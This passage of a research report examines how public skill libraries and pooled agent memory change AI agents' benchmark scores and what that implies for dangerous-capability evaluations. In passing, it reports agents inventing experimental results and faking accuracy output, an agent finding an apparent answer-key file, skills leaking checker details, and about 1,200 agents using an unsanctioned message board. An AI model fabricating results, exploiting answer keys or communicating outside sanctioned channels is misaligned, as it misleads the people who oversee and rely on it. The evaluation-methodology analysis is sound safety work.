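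During actual work the agents were much less selective. The share of opened skills that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% in the smallest pools to 3.3% in the largest, yet the pass rate rose slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%. This is partly because the agents opened so many skills that they often read the right one. A related skill can also help even if it isn't the official one. But even the smallest pools contained distractors, and Liu and colleagues saw Claude lose half its uplift in a set of only five skills, so much of the loss may already have occurred in the smallest pools.

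A library can also do harm by the amount of text it adds. *EconSkills* (Quan and Liu, 2026) tested 50 skills for finding economic figures on official websites, each taken from a successful run. A typical skill explains how to look up a euro exchange rate at the European Central Bank and reminds the agent to check that the rate isn't inverted. On 100 new tasks of the same kinds, giving the agent the one matching skill raised its success rate from 41.0% to 49.3%.

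Most of that advantage disappeared when the agent worked from the library. Quan and Liu ran 360 tasks once in each of several conditions, of which these are the main ones:

| Skills in the prompt | Tasks with a matching skill (150) | Other tasks (210) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 16.7% | 28.1% |
| Five retrieved | 48.0% | 14.3% | 28.3% |
| Five random | 41.3% | 12.4% | 24.4% |
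| All 50 | 18.0% | 6.7% | 11.4% |

The agent with five retrieved skills tied with the baseline because it solved six more tasks where the library had a match and five fewer where it didn't. Neither change is reliable with one run per task, and the 150 matched tasks include the 50 that the skills came from. In some of the recorded runs, a roughly relevant skill kept the agent on the wrong page after the agent had stopped making progress, which may be how a poor match hurts.

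The drop to 11.4% with all 50 skills is far too large to be chance, but it was measured with 50 full procedures pasted into the prompt. The standard skill format avoids this by loading skills in stages, so someone with 50 installed skills should not expect their agent to lose more than half its successes.

### What adapting the skills recovers

Liu and colleagues also tested a way to recover some of the loss. The agent first made a practice attempt at the task with the skills it had found. It judged its own result without access to the checker, noted which advice had worked, and wrote a new set of skills that combined the useful parts. A fresh run then used the new set.

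One example is a programming task that splits a neural network's calculations across several processors. Claude found two partly relevant skills but opened only one, which explained how to divide the weights but left out a step needed for training. Its solution failed with more than one processor. After the practice attempt, Claude merged the two skills into one, and the next run passed every test.

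When the curated skills were somewhere in the collection, adaptation raised Claude's SkillsBench score from 40.1% to 48.2%, which increased the retained share of the gain from 30% to 81%. When they weren't, adaptation didn't help, and the score went from 38.4% to 37.9%. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well the found skills covered each task, and the average was 4.0 out of 5 with the curated skills in the collection and 3.5 without them. Adaptation seems to help the agent use knowledge it has already found, but it can't replace missing knowledge.

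Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a fairer test of what a public skill library adds to ordinary work, because it was not designed with skills in mind. It has no curated skills, so the agents had only the public collection.

| Model | No skills | Skills found by search | Found skills, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.6% | 50.6% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 44.7% | 44.2% | 49.1% |

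Claude's total gain of 7.8 points is larger than the 3.0 it kept on SkillsBench, but not all of it is community uplift. The adapted condition includes a full practice attempt, and no agent in the comparison practised and wrote notes without public skills. Such an agent might also have improved. Practice did nothing for Claude on SkillsBench once the curated skills were gone, which counts against this explanation, though Kimi and Qwen gained 3.3 and 1.8 points in the same condition. The results from searching alone don't have this problem. Claude gained 3.7 points and Kimi gained 4.0, while Qwen lost 0.5.

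Improving the found skills without looking at the task took fewer resources to use but helped less. It raised Claude's score on Terminal-Bench from 61.4% to 63.3%, but slightly lowered its score on SkillsBench without curated skills.

### A strong search and an order to use the result

Cheng and colleagues got better results from public skills in two of three setups. They took the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill and searched their 37,596 marketplace skills for substitutes. For each task, they excluded records with the same text or source address as the benchmark's own skill, then narrowed the rest to 50 candidates by matching text and then by comparing meaning. Claude Opus 4.6 read these in full and ranked them, and each agent then worked with one skill at a time from the top five.

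The table gives the number of passes in 69 runs, three for each task.

| Setup | No skill | Top marketplace skill | Benchmark's own skill | Marketplace uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 25 | 29 | 34 | +5.8 pp |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenClaw | 20 | 28 | 31 | +11.6 pp |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 12 | 10 | 13 | −2.9 pp |

The retained share is 4/9, or 44%, for GPT-5.5 and 8/11, or 73%, for DeepSeek. For Qwen it would be minus 200%, but that figure is not meaningful because the benchmark's own skill improved the result by only one run. The retained share is useful only when the curated gain is clearly larger than chance would explain.

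The experiment by Cheng and colleagues differed from the one by Liu and colleagues in several ways that favour a higher figure. Cheng and colleagues told the agents to consult and use the skill, which removes most of the selection problem. A strong model ranked the skills for all three setups, whereas Kimi and Qwen had to search for themselves in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Tasks that need only one skill are also easier to match than tasks that need several, and every candidate skill had at least 100 downloads.

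Instructing the agent to use the skill may matter most. In the last search condition in Liu and colleagues' experiment, Claude opened a skill in only 16% of its runs. If a skill has no effect until an agent opens it, the average gain of 3.0 points must come from those runs, averaging about 18 points each. This estimate is very rough. Claude presumably opened skills where they looked like a good fit, so forcing it to open one in every run would not raise the average gain to 18 points.

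The marketplace results are uncertain, since GPT-5.5's gain of 5.8 points reflects a difference of just four runs. Averaging all five candidates instead of taking only the first gives uplifts of 4.1 points for GPT-5.5, 10.1 for DeepSeek and −0.9 for Qwen, so the pattern doesn't depend on a lucky first choice. However, all five candidates are compared with the same 69 baseline runs, so a baseline that was low by chance would inflate the uplift for every one. The agents without skills also had no instruction to consult anything, so the uplift includes any effect of that instruction alone.

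### Public skills in software repositories

The largest test of individual public skills found almost no average effect. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 98 public skills for software work with a real code repository. A model wrote ten programming tasks for each skill, meant to exercise what the skill is supposed to teach. Four combinations of model and harness did every task once with the skill and once without, giving 3,920 pairs of runs. The score is the share of automatic checks that the agent's work passes, so partial success counts.

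The average rose from 76.6% without skills to 76.9% with them. Failure to find or open the skill can't explain why the gain was so small, because a command at the start of the prompt loaded the full text. In 69% of pairs, the result was the same with and without the skill. In about half of those pairs, the agent failed at least one check both times, so it had room to improve.

The average includes some large changes in both directions. A skill for Viper, a library that reads a program's settings, raised the score by 17.7 points. Agents used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill but in only 20 without it. In the other runs, they wrote their own settings loader, which tended to break in cases it wasn't written to handle. A skill on asynchronous Python lowered the score by 17.0 points, with losses of similar size in all four setups.

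Skills that closely match the task can also mislead agents. In one case, the task asked for four workflow files in a folder called "ci". The skill contained a template for this kind of file, but the template's first line named a different folder. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the template, but the checker looked in "ci", and the score dropped from 100% to 12.5%.

In Han and colleagues' statistical test, four of the 98 skills helped, two did harm and 92 had no detectable effect. A test at the usual 5% level would flag about five of 98 skills even if none had any effect. The effects of the Viper and Python skills are probably real, since they are large and appear in every setup, but the other four are doubtful. The 92 remaining skills are not necessarily useless, because ten tasks are too few to detect a modest benefit.

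Han and colleagues also conclude that a skill's value depends on the setup. For 40 of the 98 skills, the same model, Kimi K2.6, scored higher with the skill in one harness and lower with it in the other. Each condition was run only once, so many of these reversals would happen by chance. A testing skill shows how a real reversal can arise. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score in Codex by 41.3 points, mainly by getting the agent to install the testing software, a step the agent had skipped in six of ten tasks without the skill. The other setups nearly always installed the software anyway and showed little consistent gain.

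Public skills sometimes help more than this when supplied directly. In *SkillNet*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 159 tasks from chains of public skills in 13 fields. Supplying those skills raised the pass rates of all eight models tested by about 3 to 14 points across easy and hard tasks combined. Agents produced the tasks and their reference solutions by working through the skills, so the tasks may favor the methods in those skills. Still, the near-zero result may be partly specific to software work, which models already handle well.

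### The average user and the determined user

The average uplift across skills estimates what a user gains by installing one plausible skill without testing it, but it can understate the gain for a user who tests several and discards the bad ones. Suppose an agent passes a certain kind of task 20% of the time without a skill. Of five relevant skills, one raises the rate to 80% and the other four lower it to 5%. The average pass rate with a skill is (80 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 20%, so the average uplift is zero. A user with many such tasks can try the skills on a few of them, keep the good one, and pass 80% of the rest.

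For a single task the advantage is smaller. A user who can recognise success, for instance because a program runs, can try each of the five skills once. The probability that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.2 × 0.95⁴, or 84%. With five attempts and no skills, it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so the library adds 17 points. An estimate for a determined user therefore needs a baseline with the same number of attempts.

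Testing each skill only a few times can also make a useless one look best. If five skills are useless and an agent passes half the time regardless, the chance that at least one skill has a perfect record after three trials each is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or 49%. The user would keep that skill and gain nothing. An evaluator who imitates this user will overestimate the uplift unless they measure the chosen skill on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

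There is some evidence that a better skill than the top-ranked one is sometimes available. In 16 of the 69 combinations of task and setup that Cheng and colleagues tested, the top-ranked skill did worse than at least one of the next four, though with three runs each some of this is chance. For a task on cleaning up laboratory measurements, the top-ranked skill converts between known units, but the task also required working out which unit each number was in. The second-ranked skill covered more of the task, with reference ranges for spotting suspicious values and a method for dropping incomplete records.

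Cheng and colleagues then reordered the candidates by how many of the task's required steps each skill supported. The new first choices scored 4.3 to 5.8 points higher than the old ones, and in the DeepSeek setup they matched the benchmark's own skills. The improvement amounts to only three or four more successful runs in each setup, and the idea for the method came from looking at these same tasks, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. A careful person could make the same comparison by reading five skill files without running them.

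## What agents gain from memory and pooled experience

A forum of agents can add to the community library only if agents write things that help other agents. There is good evidence that they can do this when they draw on completed work and something has checked which attempts succeeded, but skills that agents wrote before trying a task lowered their scores. Few studies directly test whether agents do better together than apart, and the clearest test found a gain from sharing too small to distinguish from chance.

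### Skills written in advance

Besides curated skills, Li and colleagues tested skills that agents wrote for themselves. For each SkillsBench task, they gave one session the instructions, the task's environment and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and told it to write skills for that type of task without solving the task itself. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

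All three setups did worse than with no skills. The pass rate fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Curated skills had raised the pass rates of the same three setups by 18 to 25 points.

Li and colleagues read a small set of runs with extreme results and found three causes. One was that agents often ignored the skills. In ten of twelve runs in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned them. Another was that writing skills took time needed for the task in Claude Code, where both sessions shared one run. On a 3D model conversion task, the agent produced a correct file while writing its skill, but saved it only to a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. It then ran out of time before submitting anything.

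The third cause was confident error. One skill warned that a 3D scan used millimetres and included a script that converted the units. Two later runs used the script without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well, so this failure was partly the test's fault.)

These causes don't fully explain the drop. A skill that an agent never opens can't help, but it shouldn't lower the score by 11 points either, and in Codex and Gemini CLI the skills were written in separate runs. In the benchmark's February version, the loss was only 1.3 points. It is safe to conclude that skills written in advance don't help on these tasks, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

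The clearest success came from leaked information. The session that wrote the skill could access the environment the checker would later examine, and the skill listed every page element the checker looks for.

### Skills distilled from completed runs

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared skills written before and after practice on the same benchmark, in which agents edit Excel files. It used 200 tasks for practice and another 200 for testing.

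The agent first attempts the practice tasks, and the system records each run and whether the result was correct. Copies of the same model then each read one record and propose an edit to the skill. A copy that examines a failure can open the files, compare them with the right answer and test a fix. If it can't explain the failure, the system discards that run. Finally, the model merges the edits in several rounds, keeping lessons that recur across runs and dropping quirks of a single run.

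The table shows the share of test tasks passed by two sizes of Qwen3.5, averaged over three repeats. "Revised" means revised using both successful and failed runs.

| Skill | Larger model (122B) | Smaller model (35B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| Draft from a model's own knowledge | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| The draft, revised from the larger model's runs | 40.2% | 35.7% |
| Anthropic's spreadsheet skill | 48.3% | 9.7% |
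| Anthropic's skill, revised from the larger model's runs | 69.8% | 30.8% |
| Anthropic's skill, revised from the smaller model's runs | 55.0% | 29.7% |

The draft skill made almost no difference until it was revised using the larger model's runs, after which it added 14 to 15.5 points. Anthropic's skill helped the larger model a great deal but halved the smaller one's score, and revising the skill reversed that drop. The revised skills also helped the model that hadn't produced the runs. Two models from other companies, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.5, improved with the Qwen-written skills.

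Anthropic's skill, which anyone could download, gave most of the paper's largest gain, 57.65 points. On a different set of questions about tables, the larger model scored 23.7% with the draft and 81.4% after a revision based on the smaller model's failures. With Anthropic's skill alone it scored 74.7%, less than 7 points lower. One revision of Anthropic's skill, based only on successful runs, reduced the score from 74.7% to 64.3%.

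Ni and colleagues also stored separate lessons from the same practice runs and had the agent retrieve the closest one for each new task. The larger model passed 56.0% of the spreadsheet tasks this way, compared with 69.8% using the merged skill. Retrieving only one lesson per task may have put this method at a disadvantage. Still, the result suggests that a collection of individual tips, which is roughly what a forum holds, is less useful than a document that combines them.

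*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) adds a wiki between the records and the skills. After each round of practice, one agent updates the wiki with recurring failures and strategies that worked. Another reads it and proposes a single change to the skills. The system keeps the change only if it raises the score on a separate set of validation tasks. Rejected changes stay in the wiki so that later proposals can avoid them.

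WikiSkill was tested with five models on mathematics, web search, spreadsheets, long documents and simulated household tasks. It raised the models' average scores by 12.3 to 23.9 points compared with using no skills. Trace2Skill, which also had to start from nothing in this comparison, raised them by 4.5 to 7.9 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 40.4% on four of the benchmarks without skills, 48.7% with skills developed without the wiki, and 63.7% with the full WikiSkill system.

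The agents without skills had no practice on similar tasks, so these gains include the value of that practice. This is the right comparison for estimating community uplift, because anyone who downloads a finished skill benefits from the practice without having to do it. How much they benefit depends on the model. The next table shows scores on spreadsheet tasks with skills that three models developed.

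| Model doing the task | No skill | Skill from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skill from Qwen-3.6-27B | Skill from Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6% | 21.1% | 33.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8% | 40.6% | 81.7% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3% | 37.1% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5% | 18.1% | 63.4% | 76.6% |

Skills from the 27B model more than doubled the scores of the two smaller Qwen models. The 9B model scored only 33.6% with skills from its own practice and did much better with the 27B model's skills. But skills from the smallest model cut Gemini's score by almost two thirds. They contained workarounds for the small model's weaknesses, such as writing Python commands on a single line, which kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. They also added checks that used up Gemini's limited steps.

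Weak models can still write useful skills. In mathematics, the smallest model's skills raised Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5%. Testing a skill on the model that wrote it is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work for another model. These figures also leave out the losses from searching for and selecting skills, because Tang and colleagues put the full text of every skill into the prompt.

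### Pooling the sessions of many users

The skills in both of those projects came from planned practice. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to get them from ordinary use. The system records the sessions of many users' OpenClaw agents and groups them by the skills the agents used. If the same skill worked for one user and failed for another, comparing their sessions can show what went wrong. An agent then edits the skill, writes a new one or makes no change. Overnight, the system tests each proposed change against the current version, and every user's agent gets the accepted changes the next morning.

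In the experiment, eight simulated users worked for six days on WildClawBench, a set of 60 realistic assistant tasks. All the agents ran on Qwen3-Max. Compared with the first day, scores rose by 6.3 points in social interaction, 11.8 in search, 10.2 in creative work and 8.0 in safety.

Some of these gains are probably noise. In search, 4.5 of the 11.8 points appeared after a night when the system had only retested its existing skills. In safety, the score stayed at 24% through three nights of accepted changes, and the entire gain appeared when a retest scored 32%. The system keeps the best result so far, so a lucky retest can look like lasting progress.

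The skills may also fit the benchmark too closely. The only accepted change in social interaction was to a skill named after a single benchmark task. In one image analysis example, a revised skill told the agent to look for useful files nearby, and the agent found one called "gt_boxes.json". "GT" usually stands for ground truth, so the file may have contained the correct answers.

A smaller test with three custom requests gives a better idea of what pooling could add. Success at saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100% after one round of revision supplied details of the environment that the agent had lacked, such as where to put the file. Success at working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. Pooling seems to help most with local facts such as file locations. However, Ma and colleagues had no comparison group whose agents learned separately, so the experiment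 doesn't show how much the pooling itself contributed.

### Sharing against isolation

Schmidgall and Moor (2025) did include such a comparison in *AgentRxiv*. They built a preprint server for "agent laboratories", teams of agents that read papers, run experiments and write up the results. Each laboratory wrote 40 papers while trying to find better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

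GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems with a plain prompt. The best method from a laboratory that could read its own earlier papers raised that to 78.2%. Without access to those papers, the score stopped improving at 73.4% to 73.8%. The comparison measures the value of a laboratory's own memory, since no other laboratory was contributing.

Three laboratories that shared their papers did slightly better, and their best method reached 79.8%. But they had produced 120 papers for about $280, while the single laboratory had produced 40 for $92. Spending per laboratory was roughly equal, so the averages are a fairer comparison. The sharing laboratories averaged 78.7%, and three others that worked alone averaged 77.4%. The 1.3-point difference is six or seven problems out of 500, which could easily be chance with so few laboratories.

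Schmidgall and Moor also report that sharing helped the three laboratories reach 76.2% after seven papers instead of 23. If that means seven papers each, the total is 21, and sharing saved time but very little work. The time saved could still matter to someone with a deadline and plenty of money.

In a much larger case in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board and, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Those agents shared a goal and an environment, so what one learned was likely to apply to the others, whereas agents on a public forum work for different users on different machines. The incident shows that large groups of agents can gain from communicating, but it provides little evidence of how much Moltbook adds.

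### Playbooks and project files

Memory can also help a single agent, and agents can share the memory's design. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) store lessons as a "playbook" of short, separate entries, each with counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. One copy of the model draws lessons from each run, and another turns them into new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook, so the model never rewrites the whole text.

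On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, playbooks beat other ways of adapting the prompt by an average of 10.6 points. On financial questions the advantage was 8.6 points. The agent also improved by up to 17.1 points on AppWorld without correct answers to learn from, using only feedback from its own actions, such as whether its code ran.

Zhang and colleagues also show how memory can fail. In another system, the model rewrote all its notes after each task. One rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without memory. This is a single case, but it is good reason for caution about any shared technique that has an agent repeatedly summarise its own notes.

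One model can also use a playbook built by another. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), agents improve both the contents of the memory and the procedure for building it. When a weaker model used a stronger one's memory, it lost 4% to 7% less performance than with earlier methods.

Project files such as AGENTS.md have had much weaker effects. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested them with four models in their usual coding harnesses. Files written by the models lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on 300 tasks from popular repositories and by 2 points on 138 tasks from less-known ones. On the less-known repositories, files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant.

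The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised costs by 20% to 23% with the model-written files. But these files' code overviews didn't help agents find the relevant files any sooner.

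Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no clear effect from context files either, in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code's pass rate was 53.3% without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex's was 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The test was so small that it would miss a true 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. Khatri judged that when agents narrowly failed, the cause was usually a mistake in design or implementation that no fact about the project would have fixed.

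One project's file did contain a useful warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. The comparison covers only five tasks and the pass rate didn't improve, but under a strict time limit the time saved might have raised it.

These files do less than distilled skills, probably because most of what they describe is already in the code, where a capable agent can read it. A distilled skill instead records mistakes a model has made and ways to avoid them.

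### What pooling depends on

Agents' accounts of their own work are too unreliable to pool without checking. Some agents in AgentRxiv wrote papers with invented results, and some wrote code that printed realistic accuracy figures without running the method. Schmidgall and Moor had people check the code and output before counting any score. Checking can take little effort when the task gives clear feedback, as in AppWorld, but many office tasks don't give such feedback.

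Pooled lessons also need to come from similar tasks. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed skills for an in-car assistant from GPT-5.5's runs. The share of tasks that GPT-5.5 solved in all three attempts rose from 59.9% to 94.5%, but the skills were developed on those same tasks. The same skills raised another company's model, GLM-5.2, from 62.8% to 84.8%. On a hidden set of tasks, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 70%, about 20 points above its baseline. This is still a large gain, but the hidden tasks were also requests to an in-car assistant, so someone whose agent does different work should expect less.

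The lessons also need filtering. WikiSkill filters them with validation tasks, and Trace2Skill favors lessons that recur. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) describes a design closer to a forum, in which science agents review each other's findings and store results in a shared archive. Moltbook's votes filter out very little, and its agents tend to forget what they read.

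A company that runs many agents on similar work can check results and filter lessons privately, so it is better placed than strangers on a forum to produce useful skills. If it publishes a skill, other people's agents can benefit without repeating the work, as long as the skill suits their model and task.

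## What access to assume, and what margin to leave

An evaluator who wants a score to hold after release can give the agent the public material during the test, or test without it and leave a safety margin between the measured score and the danger threshold to allow for later improvement. Most evaluators need some of both, because the material available during the test won't include skills published afterward.

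### The argument for testing with public material

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evaluations inform decisions about deployed systems.
2. Deployed systems can reach public skills, scripts and advice.
3. This material can raise the success rate.
4. A test without it can therefore understate the risk.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities inform decisions about deployment. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. These levels concern models with tools. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this level as the ability, "with the right tools and access", to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems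 without a person guiding each step. A score for the model without tools would be weak evidence of that ability. Some evaluations have other purposes. A team comparing two training methods needs identical conditions for both models, and a changing library would make the comparison harder.

Whether a deployed system can reach public material depends on how its owner has set it up. A coding agent with a command line can install a skill with one command, but a customer-service agent that can only look up orders can't, so the skills on ClawHub won't change what it does. The agent's own access matters less for misuse, because a person who wants a skill can download it and paste it into the conversation.

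Assuming access to only the public library may also understate what some actors have. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that a state may have a private database of vulnerabilities that no evaluator can see.

There is evidence that public skills raise success, but Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 3 to 4 points when it had to find them itself. Nearly all the tasks in the studies of skills were harmless office, science or programming work, so the gains could be quite different on the tasks that matter for a danger threshold.

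Even if all three premises hold, it follows only that a test can understate the risk. The decision changes only if the unmeasured gain would push the score over the threshold. If the threshold is 50% of the tasks and an agent passes 12%, a library that adds 4 points, or even 20, makes no difference. If the agent passes 47%, 4 more points would put it over the threshold. An evaluator therefore always needs some estimate of the gain, but needs a full test with the library only when the score is close enough to the threshold for that gain to matter.

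### Objections

The library changes daily. Freezing a dated copy makes a test repeatable, but the copy soon goes out of date. That justifies adding a margin for later growth, but it doesn't justify leaving out material that was already public on the day of the test.

Scores are also hard to compare when the library changes. If one model scores 40% with the March library and its successor scores 46% with the September one, the extra 6 points could come from the model or the library. Also running every model without a library solves most of this problem, because those scores stay comparable. Rerunning the older model with the September library then shows how much the library contributed. These additions can double or triple the number of runs, which is a burden with long tasks, but an evaluator can limit the library runs to a sample.

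The average gain is too small to bother with when a model is far from the threshold. Close to the threshold, the average is the wrong figure to use, because a determined attacker will look for an exceptional skill, like the one for Viper. The attacker would still have to find such a skill and recognise its value, and agents have been bad at both.

METR's result for Claude Code and Codex supports the related objection that good in-house elicitation already covers the library's contents, but only for workflow advice, not for undocumented facts about somebody's software. Evaluators who think their scaffold covers the library can check by running it with and without the library on a sample of tasks that the agent failed. They need to rerun the tasks in both conditions, because some will pass on a second try even without the library. If the library makes no difference, they have evidence for leaving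 it out.

The last objection is that strong testing spreads the capability it measures. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, agents lost most of the gain from skills when they had to find and select the skills themselves. An evaluator who collects the best public skills for breaking into networks has already done that work, and publishing the collection would give it to attackers, even if every file was already public. The evaluator can keep the collection private and publish its date, size, sources and measured effect, but then outsiders can't check the files for leaked answers the way Zhang and Long did with SkillsBench. Letting a few independent evaluators inspect the files in confidence is a reasonable compromise.

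### How much elicitation is enough

METR's guidelines aim for a score that represents what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". METR doesn't expect evaluators to do all of this in advance. They start with basic training in following instructions and using tools, and with the best scaffold available. The scaffold must at least allow step-by-step reasoning and provide a command line and some way to manage long tasks. They then study why the agent still fails on a set of practice tasks. How they treat a failure in the final test depends on its cause.

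| Cause of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test | Shared material that might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple fix works everywhere | The agent submits an answer unchecked, with plenty of budget left | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success | A general reminder or a better harness |
| Tradeoff: a simple fix works here but may do harm elsewhere | The browsing tool can't read some websites | Fix it, or first work on it in practice and then accept what remains | A skill for the website |
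| Real: no obvious fix | The agent lacks a fact specific to the task | Work on it in practice, then leave remaining failures in the score | A skill that contains the fact |

The last column applies METR's categories to the community library, which hardly existed when METR devised them. If an agent fails because it lacks a fact that helps on every task, such as today's date, the failure is spurious, and the evaluator adds the fact to the prompt. If the missing fact helps on only one task, the failure counts as real and lowers the score. That score will be too low if agents in deployment can find a skill containing the fact. An evaluator can correct for this by supplying the library before the final test and treating any remaining failures as real.

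METR also wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that another team probably couldn't do much better. Ideally, another team then tries to do better. An evaluator who has never run the agent with public skills has little basis for such a declaration. METR based the guidelines on its experience testing models, but it describes them as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

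Google DeepMind's standard is what a motivated bad actor would do with the model. This focuses on the right person but has no clear stopping point, because such a person can always try one more prompt or skill. Evaluators can make the standard workable by setting a time and money budget for the imagined attacker and stopping once they have spent at least that much themselves.

Goemans and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), build the attacker into a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Theirs is an inability argument, which means it tries to show that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. In outline, it works like this:

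1. Describe an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a person without technical training uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as security exercises in which the agent must find a hidden string.
3. Establish how well people at different skill levels do on these tasks.
4. Show that the model doesn't raise the attacker to the next skill level, in this case that of a cybersecurity apprentice.
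5. Show that the evaluators elicited the model's abilities as fully as this attacker could.

In the last step, Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for unsophisticated attackers, but for sophisticated ones they want evaluators to add tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning and improve them until returns diminish. Public skills weaken the link between an attacker's ability and the quality of their setup. A novice can't write a good exploitation script but can install one that an expert wrote. Because the novice may still choose badly, evaluators should assume access to whatever a novice's agent could find and install, rather than to the expert's whole toolkit.

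Goemans and colleagues suggest keeping up with new techniques by watching agent benchmark leaderboards and technical communities such as GitHub. They acknowledge that some people have reasons to keep improvements secret, so they recommend conservative thresholds. Skill registries rank skills by installs, not by how much each one raises a score, which makes them harder to watch than leaderboards.

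### What the EU Code and company policies require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet some of their obligations under the AI Act. Its rules on testing are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign it commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting scaffolds, tools and computation during the test, and by fine-tuning the model. At the least, they must match:

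- the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being tested
- the context in which they expect people to use the model, for instance with equivalent scaffolds or tools

The expected context includes products the developer plans or is considering. It also includes products people already build on similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of the new model. If customers of a developer's current model routinely install public skills, the natural reading of these rules is that tests of the next model should allow for them, although the rules don't mention skills or registries by name. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission cites the same rules as covering agentic use.

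Developers who sign must also include a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation in the tests and for improvements in capability after them. The Code gives no figure for this margin, which only has to be "appropriate" to the risk. But developers must explain the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold. A developer could, for example, name a public skill that raises the pass rate on the tested tasks by 5 points as one such condition.

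After release, the developer must keep gathering information about the model, and the Code's suggested methods include monitoring software repositories and public forums. The developer must update its report if the model's capabilities or uses change materially, for instance through access to additional tools. For a company's most capable models, an update is due at least every six months, unless capabilities, propensities and affordances have stayed the same or another exception applies. Unchanged weights would be a weak basis for claiming that nothing has changed if the stock of usable skills had grown several times over, because affordances include access to tools.

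The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these rules with the practice of eight companies. The methods it records include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and up to five attempts per question in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both methods capture some of what a persistent user would gain, but neither gives the agent any facts it doesn't already have.

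OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. OpenAI also plans to combine frequent, inexpensive evaluations with occasional thorough ones. It plans to test more often because it can now improve models without major new training runs.

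OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the Critical level. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded that the model did. This change doesn't show how much improved tools contributed. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also revising the framework itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets rules for the timing, contents and external review of Risk Reports. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has had the power since April to request an external review and to approve or reject the reviewers. A reviewer with enough access could ask which public skills the tests included and rerun some of the tests with a current skill library.

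### Leaving a margin

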